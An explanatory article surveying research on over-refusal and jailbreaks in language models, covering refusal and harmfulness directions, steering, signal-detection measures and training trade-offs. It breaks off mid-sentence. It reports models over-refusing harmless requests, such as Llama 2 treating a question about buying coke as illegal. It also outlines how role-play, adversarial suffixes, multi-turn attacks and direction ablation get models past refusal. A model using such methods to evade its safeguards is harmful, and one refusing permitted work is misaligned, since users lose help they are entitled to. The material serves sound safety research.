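# Why reducing over-refusal in language models can weaken their resistance to jailbreaks

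## Over-refusal, jailbreaks and how a model comes to refuse

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Trained models still sometimes refuse harmless requests that their own policy allows, which is called over-refusal. They also sometimes make the opposite error and answer a harmful request because the user has reworded it or framed it in a way that gets past the training. A request altered this way is called a jailbreak.

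Over-refusal makes a model less useful, so researchers have tried to reduce it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) adjusted four small open models so that they would stop refusing harmless requests. The adjusted models still refused most harmful requests that were made directly, but they were easier to jailbreak than before. One possibility is that refusing harmless requests and complying with jailbreaks both depend on the same decision inside the model, in which case a developer cannot reduce one error without increasing the other. If the two errors depend on different things, the weaker resistance to jailbreaks may come from crude methods, and better methods could avoid it.

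### Two errors and four kinds of request

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early systematic account of over-refusal, which they called exaggerated safety. In their best-known example, Meta's chat model Llama 2 was asked where to buy a can of coke and warned that the question contained a harmful and illegal request, apparently mistaking the soft drink for cocaine. With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of 250 safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a protective system prompt reduced its unsafe answers but also made it refuse some safe questions.

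The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak in its glossary as a direct attack, meaning one made by the system's own user, that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Role-play is a mild example. The user asks the model to speak as an all-knowing character, then asks the character for something the model would otherwise have refused to provide.

Both definitions assume that someone can tell which requests are harmful, which is not always easy. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a holiday show or building explosives, and could ask in the same words either way. This is why the definition of over-refusal mentions the model's own policy. If the policy requires a refusal, the model is not making a mistake by refusing, even if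 the policy is a bad one.

Goyal and Daumé's experiments use four kinds of request, and the examples below follow theirs.

| Kind of request | Example | Right response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Why is water important to human life? | Answer | Over-refusal |
| Pseudo-harmful | How can I make a realistic prop knife for a play? | Answer | Over-refusal |
| Plain harmful | A direct request for bomb-making instructions | Refuse | Harmful answer |
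| Jailbroken | The same request inside a role-play | Refuse | Harmful answer |

A pseudo-harmful request is harmless but looks harmful because of its words or topic. Most over-refusal involves these requests, since few models refuse requests that are plainly harmless. Papers use different names for them. For example, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into harmful, benign and "over-refusal samples", meaning harmless requests that a model is likely to reject. It has no separate category for jailbreaks.

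### How developers train refusal

After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add the habit later, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. These examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

The fine-tuning sets used to teach refusal can be quite small. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions with answers and only 256 harmful requests with refusals. The refusals in such data tend to begin with a stock apology, followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused the harmless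 request to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective of this kind of training as a weighted sum:

L = α · L(harmful, refusal) + (1 − α) · L(harmless, answer), with α between 0 and 1.

Each L on the right is a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the replies the developer wants. For a request x with wanted reply y, the usual loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the total.

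The weight α sets how much the refusals in the training data count relative to the harmless examples. At α = 1 the model learns only from refusals. Xue and colleagues say that a larger α should make a model more robust to attack but less reliable on ordinary tasks. They took harmful requests from the training data, removed the harmful part, and gave the harmless remainder to a version of Llama 3 that had previously lost most of its tendency to refuse. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of these requests. After training, it refused all of them with α = 1 and 71% with α = 0.2. Lowering α therefore reduced over-refusal but left most of it in place, at least on requests so close to the harmful training data.

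*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports the more familiar converse of the opening puzzle, that most safety-trained models over-refuse more as they become safer against harmful content. This is roughly what we would expect if a single weight controlled the trade-off between refusing and answering.

In its basic form, the formula has a term for plain harmful requests and a term for harmless ones, but none for pseudo-harmful requests or jailbreaks. A model's response to those depends on how it generalises from its training examples, and errors in that generalisation produce both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks. Developers can add the missing kinds of request to the data. Chen and colleagues train on pseudo-harmful requests with helpful answers, alongside the usual two sets, because they observe that models may keep refusing such requests even when the training labels are correct.

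Models can also learn when to refuse through reinforcement learning, in which they write their own replies and are rewarded for good ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies this to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It rewards an explicit safety check on every request, followed by a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an answer if it is harmless but resembles a harmful one. Whatever the method, models have traditionally been trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to make this choice based on the user's intent, and argues that this is brittle when the intent is obscured. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an approach that judges the safety of the reply instead and lets the model help as much as safety allows.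 Most experiments on the link between over-refusal and jailbreaks, however, concern models trained either to comply or to refuse.

### Activations, directions and steering

Researchers look inside the model to find out whether the two errors come from the same decision. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents the text up to that point. This list is called the activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe how it develops in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The activation starts as a code for the token alone, and each layer then adds information from earlier tokens and the result of processing each position by itself. The activation after the last layer determines the probabilities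 for the next token.

A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Many researchers hold that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving an activation in one direction makes the text more about humour, for example. A refusal direction is one along which the model's tendency to refuse rises or falls, and a harmfulness direction is one along which its internal judgement that a request is harmful strengthens or weakens.

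The commonest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and token position each time, averages within each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each sort to compute a candidate vector v for every layer and every token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each sort and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate and describes it as the difference between two centroids, where a centroid is the average of a set of points.

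Steering uses such a vector to change the model's behaviour while it runs, without altering its parameters. If h is an activation, the steered activation is

h' = h + αv.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with invented means of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v = (2, 0). Adding v to an average harmless request moves it to (3, 1), the harmful mean, and the model should begin to refuse it. Subtracting v from an average harmful request moves it to (1, 1), the harmless mean. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, adding a positive multiple of such a vector induces refusal even of harmless requests, while adding a negative multiple suppresses refusal of harmful ones. A related operation, ablation, removes an activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

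The α in this equation is a steering strength, unrelated to the α in the training loss. The latter is a weight between 0 and 1 that applies only during training, whereas the steering strength can be any number, positive or negative, and an operator can change it between requests. Whether a positive α increases or reduces refusal depends on the order of the subtraction that produced the vector. Goyal and Daumé build vectors that point towards answering, so a positive α reduces refusal in their experiments, where they tried strengths from 0.5 to 4.

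Papers also differ in where they add the steering vector. Arditi and colleagues add it at one layer and all token positions, whereas *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds it again at each token the model generates.

Difference of means picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets of requests. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so in these sets the model's judgment that a request is harmful almost always coincides with its being about to refuse. A vector estimated from them could therefore be a refusal direction, a harmfulness direction or a mixture. *Genesis Steering* (2026) notes, citing work from 2025, that models can represent refusal and harmfulness separately. To tell them apart, a researcher needs requests for which the two differ, and the obvious candidates are pseudo-harmful requests that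 the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

### Measuring the errors

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that the model answers. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Its attack success rate would be zero and its false refusal rate 100%.

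Studies also differ in how they identify refusals. Xue and colleagues search the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count anything without one as an answer. This takes little compute, but it counts a rambling reply with no harmful content as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues also look for refusal phrases, but add a second model that judges whether the reply is unsafe. Kim and Kim use a language model judge to separate real answers from partial refusals and overcautious replies. I would be wary of comparing rates across these studies, even on the same requests.

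The word "jailbreak" causes more confusion, because papers use it in two senses. In the strict sense, used by NIST and by Goyal and Daumé, a jailbreak is an attempt to get around the model's restrictions, typically by disguising the request. In the loose sense, it is any harmful request that the model answers, disguised or not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the loose sense in *LLM-VA*, where they define a jailbreak as answering harmful inputs. Xue and colleagues describe jailbreaks as crafted prompts, but most of their tests of "jailbreak defence" use undisguised harmful requests. The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous in the same way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, it means the share of replies that bypass refusal, and the requests are undisguised.

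After the adjustment, Goyal and Daumé's models mostly continued to refuse plain harmful requests but became more vulnerable to disguised ones. Testing only plain requests would have made the adjustment look safe.

### Three explanations

One view, which goes back to the single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, is that a single decision boundary in activation space separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. On this view, moving the boundary so that the model answers harmless requests that look harmful also makes it answer jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues hold instead that models judge harm and decide whether to answer along nearly independent directions, and that over-refusal and successful jailbreaks both occur when the decision fails to follow the judgement. Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, where harmless wording such as "can you help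 me" appears alongside harmful requests and becomes a cue for refusal by itself.

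## The view that one boundary governs both errors

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on a single quantity by looking for one direction that could switch it off and on in each of thirteen open chat models. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers found such a direction in every model. Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 plain harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction from the models' activations, the models largely stopped refusing and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Nothing in the request looked harmful, so the refusal came from the change to the activations.

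Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, which suggests that the removal affected refusal without broadly damaging the models. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

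Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. If they are right, over-refusal and successful jailbreaks look like the same kind of mistake, in which a request lies at the wrong point along the direction. The model refuses a pseudo-harmful request because it lies too far along, and answers a jailbroken request because it does not lie far enough.

However, removing or adding a whole direction is a drastic change. It shows that the direction can override the model's decision, but not that it alone determines the decision in ordinary borderline cases. Arditi and colleagues also do not establish what the direction represents, and they warn that the result may not hold for larger or newer models. Later studies have found several directions that control refusal.

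### Refusal as a threshold on a score

The single-boundary view is easiest to test when it takes the form of a threshold. Let h be the activation for a request and w a fixed direction. The request's score is

s = ⟨w, h⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. The model refuses when s is greater than a threshold τ. The decision boundary is then the flat surface where s = τ, and a harmful request's safety margin is s − τ.

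Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the new score is

⟨w, h + αv⟩ = ⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩ = s + α⟨w, v⟩.

The added term α⟨w, v⟩ does not contain h, so it is the same for every request. The model now refuses when s > τ − α⟨w, v⟩. Steering against refusal makes α⟨w, v⟩ negative, which has the same effect as raising τ. With the earlier invented vector v = (2, 0), and with w = (1, 0) and τ = 2, a strength of α = −0.5 lowers every score by 1, so the model behaves as if τ were 3. The scores of a harmless question about a prop knife and a jailbroken request for bomb-making instructions fall by the same amount.

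This algebra is exact for the score, but a real model processes the steered activation through many further layers, so its behaviour may not follow the score as closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive a version that uses probabilities instead of a sharp cut-off. If p is the probability of some behaviour, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). They argue that adding a steering vector changes the log-odds by the same constant for every input. Such a shift changes the probability most in borderline cases. Lowering the log-odds of refusal by 2 cuts a 50% chance of refusal to 12%, but a 99.3% chance only to 95.3%.

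Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on personas, such as whether Llama-3.1-8B answers yes-or-no questions as a narcissist would. They did not test it on refusal. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula failed at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) tested this more directly in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* by steering refusal in ten open models. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. They argue that the refusal score needs its own reference point because an activation of all zeros does not correspond to an absence of refusal. When they added a fixed multiple of the refusal vector, the outcome still depended on the prompt, and at some strengths the model refused harmful prompts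 but answered harmless ones. We would expect this if steering shifts every score by the same amount.

Marshall and colleagues then set the activation's component along the vector to a chosen value, whatever it had been before. Fixing that one number made Llama 3 8B almost equally likely to refuse harmful and harmless prompts, which is some of the best evidence for a single score. The researchers think the small remaining gap could mean that the vector was flawed or that the method did not fully erase the original information. In some of the other models, no steering method gave full control over refusal.

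### Where the different requests lie

A shared threshold links the two errors only if pseudo-harmful and jailbroken requests have similar scores. Two papers provide reasonable evidence that pseudo-harmful requests lie close to the boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that over-refusal is most likely for harmless prompts near the harmful region of activation space. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), classifiers that could tell harmless from malicious prompts by their activations labeled most over-refused prompts malicious.

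Jailbreaks seem to move prompts towards the boundary from the harmful side. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that successful attacks moved harmful prompts further towards the harmless cluster than failed ones did, especially in Llama models. In Gemma 7B the movement was less uniform. Arditi and colleagues examined an adversarial suffix, an optimised string of text that an attacker appends to a request. The suffix suppressed the refusal direction until harmful requests looked much like harmless ones, while random strings of the same length had little effect. They studied only one suffix, on one small model.

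Other results are harder to explain with a single score. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal in most models, but attacks that weakened it more did not clearly succeed more often. *HARC* (2026) reports that some classes of attack lower the refusal signal, some lower the harmfulness signal, and some lower both.

### A worked example

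Suppose the scores of each kind of request follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1.5 for pseudo-harmful requests, 2 for jailbroken ones and 4 for plain harmful ones. The numbers are invented, but their order follows the evidence above. The model then refuses a share Φ(mean − τ) of each kind, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

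| Kind of request | Mean score | Refusals at τ = 1 | Refusals at τ = 2 | Refusals at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmful | 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| Jailbroken | 2 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Plain harmful | 4 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84% |

Raising τ from 1 to 2 cuts false refusals from 69% to 31%. Refusal of plain harmful requests falls only from 99.9% to 97.7%, so the model still looks safe on them. But refusal of jailbroken requests falls from 84% to 50%, so the attack success rate roughly triples, from 16% to 50%.

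Every request has lost one unit of safety margin, but the model's response changes only for requests whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. For plain harmful requests, that range is two to three standard deviations below the mean and contains about 2% of them. For jailbroken requests, it runs from the mean to one standard deviation below it and contains 34%.

A test on plain harmful requests therefore misses the loss. After the change to τ = 2, a developer who tried 100 such requests would see about two harmful answers on average, and in about one such test in ten would see none. The damage becomes obvious on plain requests only around τ = 3, when the model already answers 84% of jailbroken ones. Goyal and Daumé saw much the same pattern in their steered models.

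The severity of the trade-off depends on where the jailbroken requests lie. If their mean were 4, the same as for the plain ones, the developer could remove most false refusals while letting few more harmful requests through. If it were below 1.5, any threshold that stopped most jailbreaks would also block most pseudo-harmful requests.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long had a way to separate a moved threshold from a real improvement in judgement. Signal detection theory describes an observer with two numbers: sensitivity, which measures how well the observer tells two kinds of case apart, and criterion, which measures how readily the observer says yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, FA its false refusal rate, and z the inverse of Φ. Then

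sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A higher c means that the model refuses less readily. In the worked example, comparing jailbroken with pseudo-harmful requests at the lower threshold gives a z(H) of 1 and a z(FA) of 0.5, so d′ is 0.5 and c is −0.75. At τ = 2, d′ is still 0.5, but c rises to 0.25. Raising the threshold makes the model answer both kinds of request more often without making it better at telling them apart.

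In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering, with an average criterion of 0.30 against 0.55. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

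So system prompts seem to act mostly on the threshold. However, the experiment measured how well models separate undisguised harmful requests from safe ones, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The formulas also assume that scores for safe and unsafe requests have the same spread. For each of the three frontier models, the experiment included only 28 to 30 requests.

Steering has a similar effect in a different setting. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Steering made the models more likely to recommend action. When the researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, sensitivity did not change significantly. They point out that moving the criterion only exchanges one error for another and cannot raise accuracy beyond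 what sensitivity allows. Training on correct answers did raise sensitivity, but the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

Several studies have found more than one refusal direction, but that does not by itself remove the trade-off. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal both rose with steering strength along every direction tested. The curves were similar, though some directions were slightly more selective than others at moderate strengths.

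### A trade-off seen in training

The same exchange of errors can appear when developers retrain a model. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method for defending models against multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful goal over several turns of a conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply to encourage and a harmful one to discourage. To protect the model's general abilities, they added a penalty on steep changes in the training loss. The penalty radius sets how far from the current parameters the method checks when it estimates this penalty. In their experiments, a larger radius also meant a stronger penalty.

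The table shows how often the model refused the safe prompts in XSTest and how often attacks succeeded, averaged over seven kinds of multi-turn attack. W-DOOR is an earlier training method that Li and colleagues ran on the same 400 requests.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | Mean multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.48% | 59.87% |
| W-DOOR | 11.75% | 59.28% |
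| TRACE, radius 0.01 | 12.15% | 31.32% |
| TRACE, radius 0.05 | 17.23% | 27.14% |
| TRACE, radius 0.1 | 22.93% | 25.61% |
| TRACE, radius 0.2 | 47.52% | 23.63% |

As the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.2, refusal of safe prompts rises from 12.15% to 47.52% and attack success falls from 31.32% to 23.63%. Shrinking the radius from 0.2 to 0.01 therefore reduces over-refusal but lets more attacks succeed.

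Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the refusal of safe prompts but prevents only two more attacks in every hundred. If we treat the share of failed attacks as H, d′ is about 1.65 at the smallest radius and 0.78 at the largest. If only the threshold had moved, d′ would have stayed at 1.65, and a model that refused 47.52% of safe prompts would have let through only about 6% of attacks. This calculation is rough because an attack counts as successful if any turn succeeds, but it suggests that a larger radius also made the model worse at distinguishing safe prompts from attacks.

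The pattern also does not hold over the whole range of the setting. Attack success was lowest, at 20.89%, with no penalty, but the model's general abilities were somewhat weaker. Li and colleagues give no XSTest figure for that version.

Li and colleagues' measure of attack success can count over-refusals as successful defences. In one of their examples, the supposed attack was a request for insulting criticism of a president. The model declined to discuss criticism of political leaders, describing it as illegal or harmful, and the automated judge recorded a successful defence. Li and colleagues themselves call this refusal an over-refusal. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal.

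### Predictions and a weak point

If one boundary governs both errors, steering that reduces false refusals should always make jailbreaks succeed more often, as long as the scores of harmless and jailbroken requests overlap. Refusals should fall more for jailbroken requests than for plain harmful ones. If two steering vectors bring the same model to the same false refusal rate, they should also produce the same attack success rate, because each has only moved τ to the same place. A vector that lowered one error rate without changing the other would count against the view.

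Training can change the scores as well as the threshold, so the view holds here only if no training method separates pseudo-harmful requests from jailbreaks much better than another. The comparison between W-DOOR and TRACE counts against this. W-DOOR refuses 11.75% of safe prompts and TRACE at its smallest radius refuses 12.15%, but attacks succeed 59.28% of the time against W-DOOR and 31.32% against TRACE. W-DOOR also roughly doubled the original model's refusal of safe prompts while adding almost no protection from multi-turn attacks. Both methods started from the same model and requests but ended on different trade-off curves.

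A better boundary may exist even if adjusting one setting reduces one error but increases the other, because that trade-off shows only the effect of that setting. Similarly, the correlation between safety and over-refusal across models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, describes only the models that developers have built so far. Gupta and Tanwisuth found large differences in d′ between models, much larger than those between system prompts, so some models separate safe from unsafe requests better than others.

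Extending the worked example shows how a better boundary could go unnoticed. Suppose each activation has a second entry, independent of the first and also with a standard deviation of 1, which averages 0 for pseudo-harmful requests and 3 for jailbroken ones. A model that uses only the first entry still has a d′ of 0.5, and steering along that entry reduces one error only by increasing the other, whatever the strength. A boundary that used both entries would have a d′ of about 3, and could reduce both the false refusal rate and the attack success rate on jailbroken requests to about 6%.

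## The view that models judge harm and decide to refuse separately

A model may already judge whether a request is harmful, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this judgement is largely separate from the decision to refuse. If so, developers could reduce both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests by making the decision follow the judgement more closely, even if the judgement itself did not improve.

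### Where harmfulness and refusal appear in the prompt

A chat model receives the user's text inside a template of markers, and the closing markers show where the user's instruction ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refused harmful instructions much less often when these closing markers were missing. Since the instructions had not changed, the researchers suspected that the decision to refuse often forms at the closing markers.

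To test this, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. They sorted plain instructions, without jailbreaks, by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. At each position, the harmful instructions that the model correctly refused formed one reference cluster, and the harmless ones it correctly answered formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster was closer to the instructions the model had handled incorrectly.

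| Position | Harmful instructions that the model answered | Harmless instructions that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model is about to refuse or comply at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both the harmful requests a model accepted and the harmless requests it refused grouped by harmfulness in every model. Arditi and colleagues looked for their single refusal direction at positions after the end of the request, so it may describe only the decision to refuse.

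Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clusters at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still represent harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged the requests it got wrong. Clustering cannot rule this out, because both explanations predict that those requests would fall in the same clusters.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. Again, the activations for over-refused requests lay among those for harmless requests, in this case answered requests for the same task, rather than among those for refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to over-refused requests had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.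 But requests for the same task share much of their wording, and the task affected activations more than refusal did. A translation request might therefore lie near other translation requests however harmful the model judged its content to be.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues needed an experiment that changed the activations, so they computed a harmfulness direction from the clusters at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the directions had different effects.

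The researchers therefore devised a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite replies. The prompt states what a user wants to do, such as make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it has to answer harmful requests with a word of agreement and harmless ones with a word that usually goes with refusal. They then steered the model along each direction and checked whether the reply changed.

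| Request in the prompt | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake result is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since a vector that did nothing would also leave the reply at "No". The bomb result is more informative because the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a vector that strengthened the judgement of harm would have kept it at "Certainly". So the harmfulness direction seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction seems to make the model more likely to use words of refusal.

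The experiments also show that the model's judgement of harm influences its decision to refuse, because adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions makes the model refuse them. This view differs from the single-boundary view on how reliably the judgement influences the decision.

Commenting on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the user jamies questioned what counted as refusal. The paper elsewhere measured the refusal rate as the share of replies with stock phrases such as "Sorry", but in the inversion task it seemed to count replies that said "No". A model that says "No" in that task has answered the question. jamies argued that if the refusal direction mostly produced that answer, it had not produced a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

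The authors confirmed that the rate in this task was the share of "No" replies. They said the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly prompting words the model learned to use when refusing. They thought it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only the words. They expected that without the instruction to say "Certainly" or "No", results would be mixed, and the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline.

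The objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which changed the model's answer about harm regardless of what counts as a refusal. But it leaves the refusal direction less well understood. Even if that direction mainly controls the opening words of a reply, it could still determine whether the model helps, because a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

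### Reading the judgement directly

If a model often judges harm correctly even when it wrongly answers or refuses a request, a developer could use that judgement to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful or harmless according to how the model's activations cluster. They tested it on requests the model had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks, plain harmful requests it had answered, and harmless requests it had refused.

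Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%. This was one of the larger gaps, and the researchers describe the two as competitive overall. Latent Guard also did especially well on the refused harmless requests, which are an important check because a classifier that labeled everything harmful would catch every jailbreak.

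Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusals but left the internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged. Training can therefore reverse a model's decision to refuse without much change in its judgement of harm, which is hard to explain if the two are the same thing.

However, a classifier that reads activations may have learned something simpler than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. One classifier for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A method that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well on the original datasets.

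Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers were right about only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had evidently relied on phrasing.

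These failures show what the classifiers learned, which may be less than the model represents. The reply inversion test gives better evidence of what the model represents, because the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer to a question about harm. But Latent Guard's accuracy on one collection of requests may not carry over to another.

### Jailbreaks that also lower the judgement of harm

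The separate-steps view works best if jailbreaks leave the model's judgement of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong only for some kinds of attack.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery examined more attacks in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (EACL 2026), using 26 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. This controls for wording better than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts. In most models, they found that the harmfulness signal weakened at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues located the judgement of harm.

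The researchers then tested how much this weakening contributed to the attacks. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the change it caused in the activations to get a jailbreak vector. They subtracted this vector from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks of the same and other kinds that had previously succeeded. They then repeated the test after removing the harmfulness component from the vector. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded in the four models easiest to jailbreak.

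| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the first three models, the vector lost much of its protective effect without the harmfulness component. These jailbreaks therefore seem to work largely by lowering the model's judgement of harm, but not entirely, since the reduced vector still stopped more attacks than a random one. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component made little difference. A role-play attack on Qwen1.5 14B succeeded about 96% of the time, though it lowered perceived harmfulness comparatively little.

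The conflict with Zhao and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but adding either Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction or their refusal direction does the same. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's direction could therefore be partly a refusal direction, in which case their experiment would overstate the loss of judgement. A reply inversion test on their direction would help to settle this.

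### Making the decision follow the judgement

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the connection by editing the model's weights. Their method, LLM-VA, starts from two vectors at each layer. The answer vector, vₐ, separates requests that the model answers from those it refuses, and the benign vector, v_b, separates harmless requests from harmful ones. They found each vector with a support vector machine, a classifier that divides two groups with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. The vector is the direction perpendicular to that surface, scaled to length 1.

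Zhang and colleagues found that the two vectors were at about 90° to each other across the layers in all 12 models they tested. They conclude that the models treat safety and answering as independent, which would explain why steering along the answer vector reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

LLM-VA instead requires an activation's projection on the answer vector to follow its projection on the benign vector. Let x be the input to one of a layer's weight matrices, W, so that the layer's output is xW. The method looks for a change Δ to the weights such that, for every x,

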